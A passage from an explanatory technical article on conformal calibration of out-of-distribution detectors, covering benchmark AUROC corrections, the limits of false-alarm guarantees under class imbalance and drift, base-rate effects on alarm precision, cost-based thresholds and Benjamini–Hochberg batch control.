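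They also applied the idea to benchmarks, where a limited number of ID test images can make a detector look better than it is. Their conformal AUROC replaces each measured false-alarm rate with a higher estimate, chosen so that, with 99% probability, none of the estimates is below the true rate. For 18 detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark, this usually lowered AUROC by one to two percentage points. For example, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10.

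Novello and colleagues note that new methods often claim the best result by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. But the correction affects the detectors similarly, and the same detector came first with and without it in all six of their comparisons. The correction is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the exact figures than the rankings. It also doesn't account for the uncertainty from a limited choice of outliers.

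### What the guarantee covers

Recent tests support the guarantee on false alarms. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), actual rates ranged from 4.93% to 5.23% over 20 repetitions with a 5% target. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) calibrated the reconstruction error of three VAEs trained on ordinary particle jets, using 500 held-out jets. All three had false-alarm rates close to the target across the whole range tested.

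The guarantee does not cover missed outliers. A detector that gave every input a random score would meet a 5% false-alarm target after calibration, but it would detect only 5% of outliers. In the jet experiment, one VAE with a 5% false-alarm rate detected about 75% of some types of unusual jets containing electrons or muons, but a far smaller share of jets from a Higgs boson decaying to gluons.

The guarantee also does not hold separately for each kind of familiar input. For example, the jet detector's false-alarm rate varied with the jets' momentum. If a rare class makes up 10% of the data, a detector could flag 41% of that class and 1% of everything else and still have an overall rate of 5%. Calibrating each class separately can prevent this but leaves fewer examples for setting each threshold.

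Karzanov and Detyniecki tried class-by-class calibration on their trained networks. Their best version had an AUROC of 98.9% on coloured digits, but on dog breeds two of the three versions scored exactly 50%. They suspect that small calibration sets made the p-values too coarse. Coarse p-values cannot explain the third version's score of 2.4%, because ties move AUROC towards 50%. It must have ranked most of the familiar dogs as stranger than the unfamiliar ones.

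The guarantee also fails when the data drift. Suppose ID scores follow a standard Gaussian during calibration and later rise by half a standard deviation, perhaps because a camera lens has become dirty. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then produces about 13%. Recalibrating on recent data can restore the rate, but only if someone has checked that those data contain no outliers.

*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors separately and warns that this gives no joint guarantee. If reconstruction error and latent distance each have a 5% false-alarm rate and either can raise an alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. Calibrating a single combined score avoids this problem.

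### When outliers are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are out-of-distribution. If it detects 80% of outliers and has a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 80 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

A higher threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more outliers. The numbers in the table hold if the ID and outlier scores are Gaussian with equal variance, and the outliers are far enough from the ID data to give the 80% detection rate above.

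| False-alarm rate | Outliers detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 of 100 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 of 100 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27 of 100 | 10 | 73% |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% avoids 396 false alarms but misses about 24 more outliers, so it is better only if missing an outlier is less than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% is better only if a miss is less than about three times as bad. A factory that scraps a cheap part after each alarm might accept many false alarms to catch a dangerous defect, but a service that sends every alarm to an expert might not.

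One can also find the best threshold directly. If a missed outlier costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, the detector should flag a score $s$ when

$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{OOD})}{p(s\mid\text{ID})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_f}{\pi\,C_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 99/20 = 4.95. In the Gaussian example, the best threshold then gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% and detects 73% of outliers.

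The frequency of readings also matters. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for industrial sensor data, which still means a false alarm about every three hours when readings arrive every ten seconds. For tasks with a clear start and end, one can set the threshold using the highest score in each normal run, as the study of robot failures does. The target false-alarm rate then limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm.

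When inputs arrive in batches, one can instead control the expected share of alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given a target share $q$, the procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $jq/m$, and flags the inputs with the $j$ smallest p-values. In one test on space shuttle sensor data, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 20%, the detector found 99% of the anomalies and 18% of its alarms were false.

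This procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. To flag 100 inputs out of 10,000 with a target of 20%, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration examples. With only 100 examples, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the procedure would flag either no inputs or at least 496.

Choosing a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms also requires estimates of how common outliers are and what fraction the detector will catch, and neither can come from ID data. If 2% of inputs were outliers instead of 1%, the 5% and 1% false-alarm rates would break even when a miss was as bad as about eight false alarms, rather than about 17. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on outliers that nobody has seen yet, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several kinds of outlier, including some close to the training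 data.
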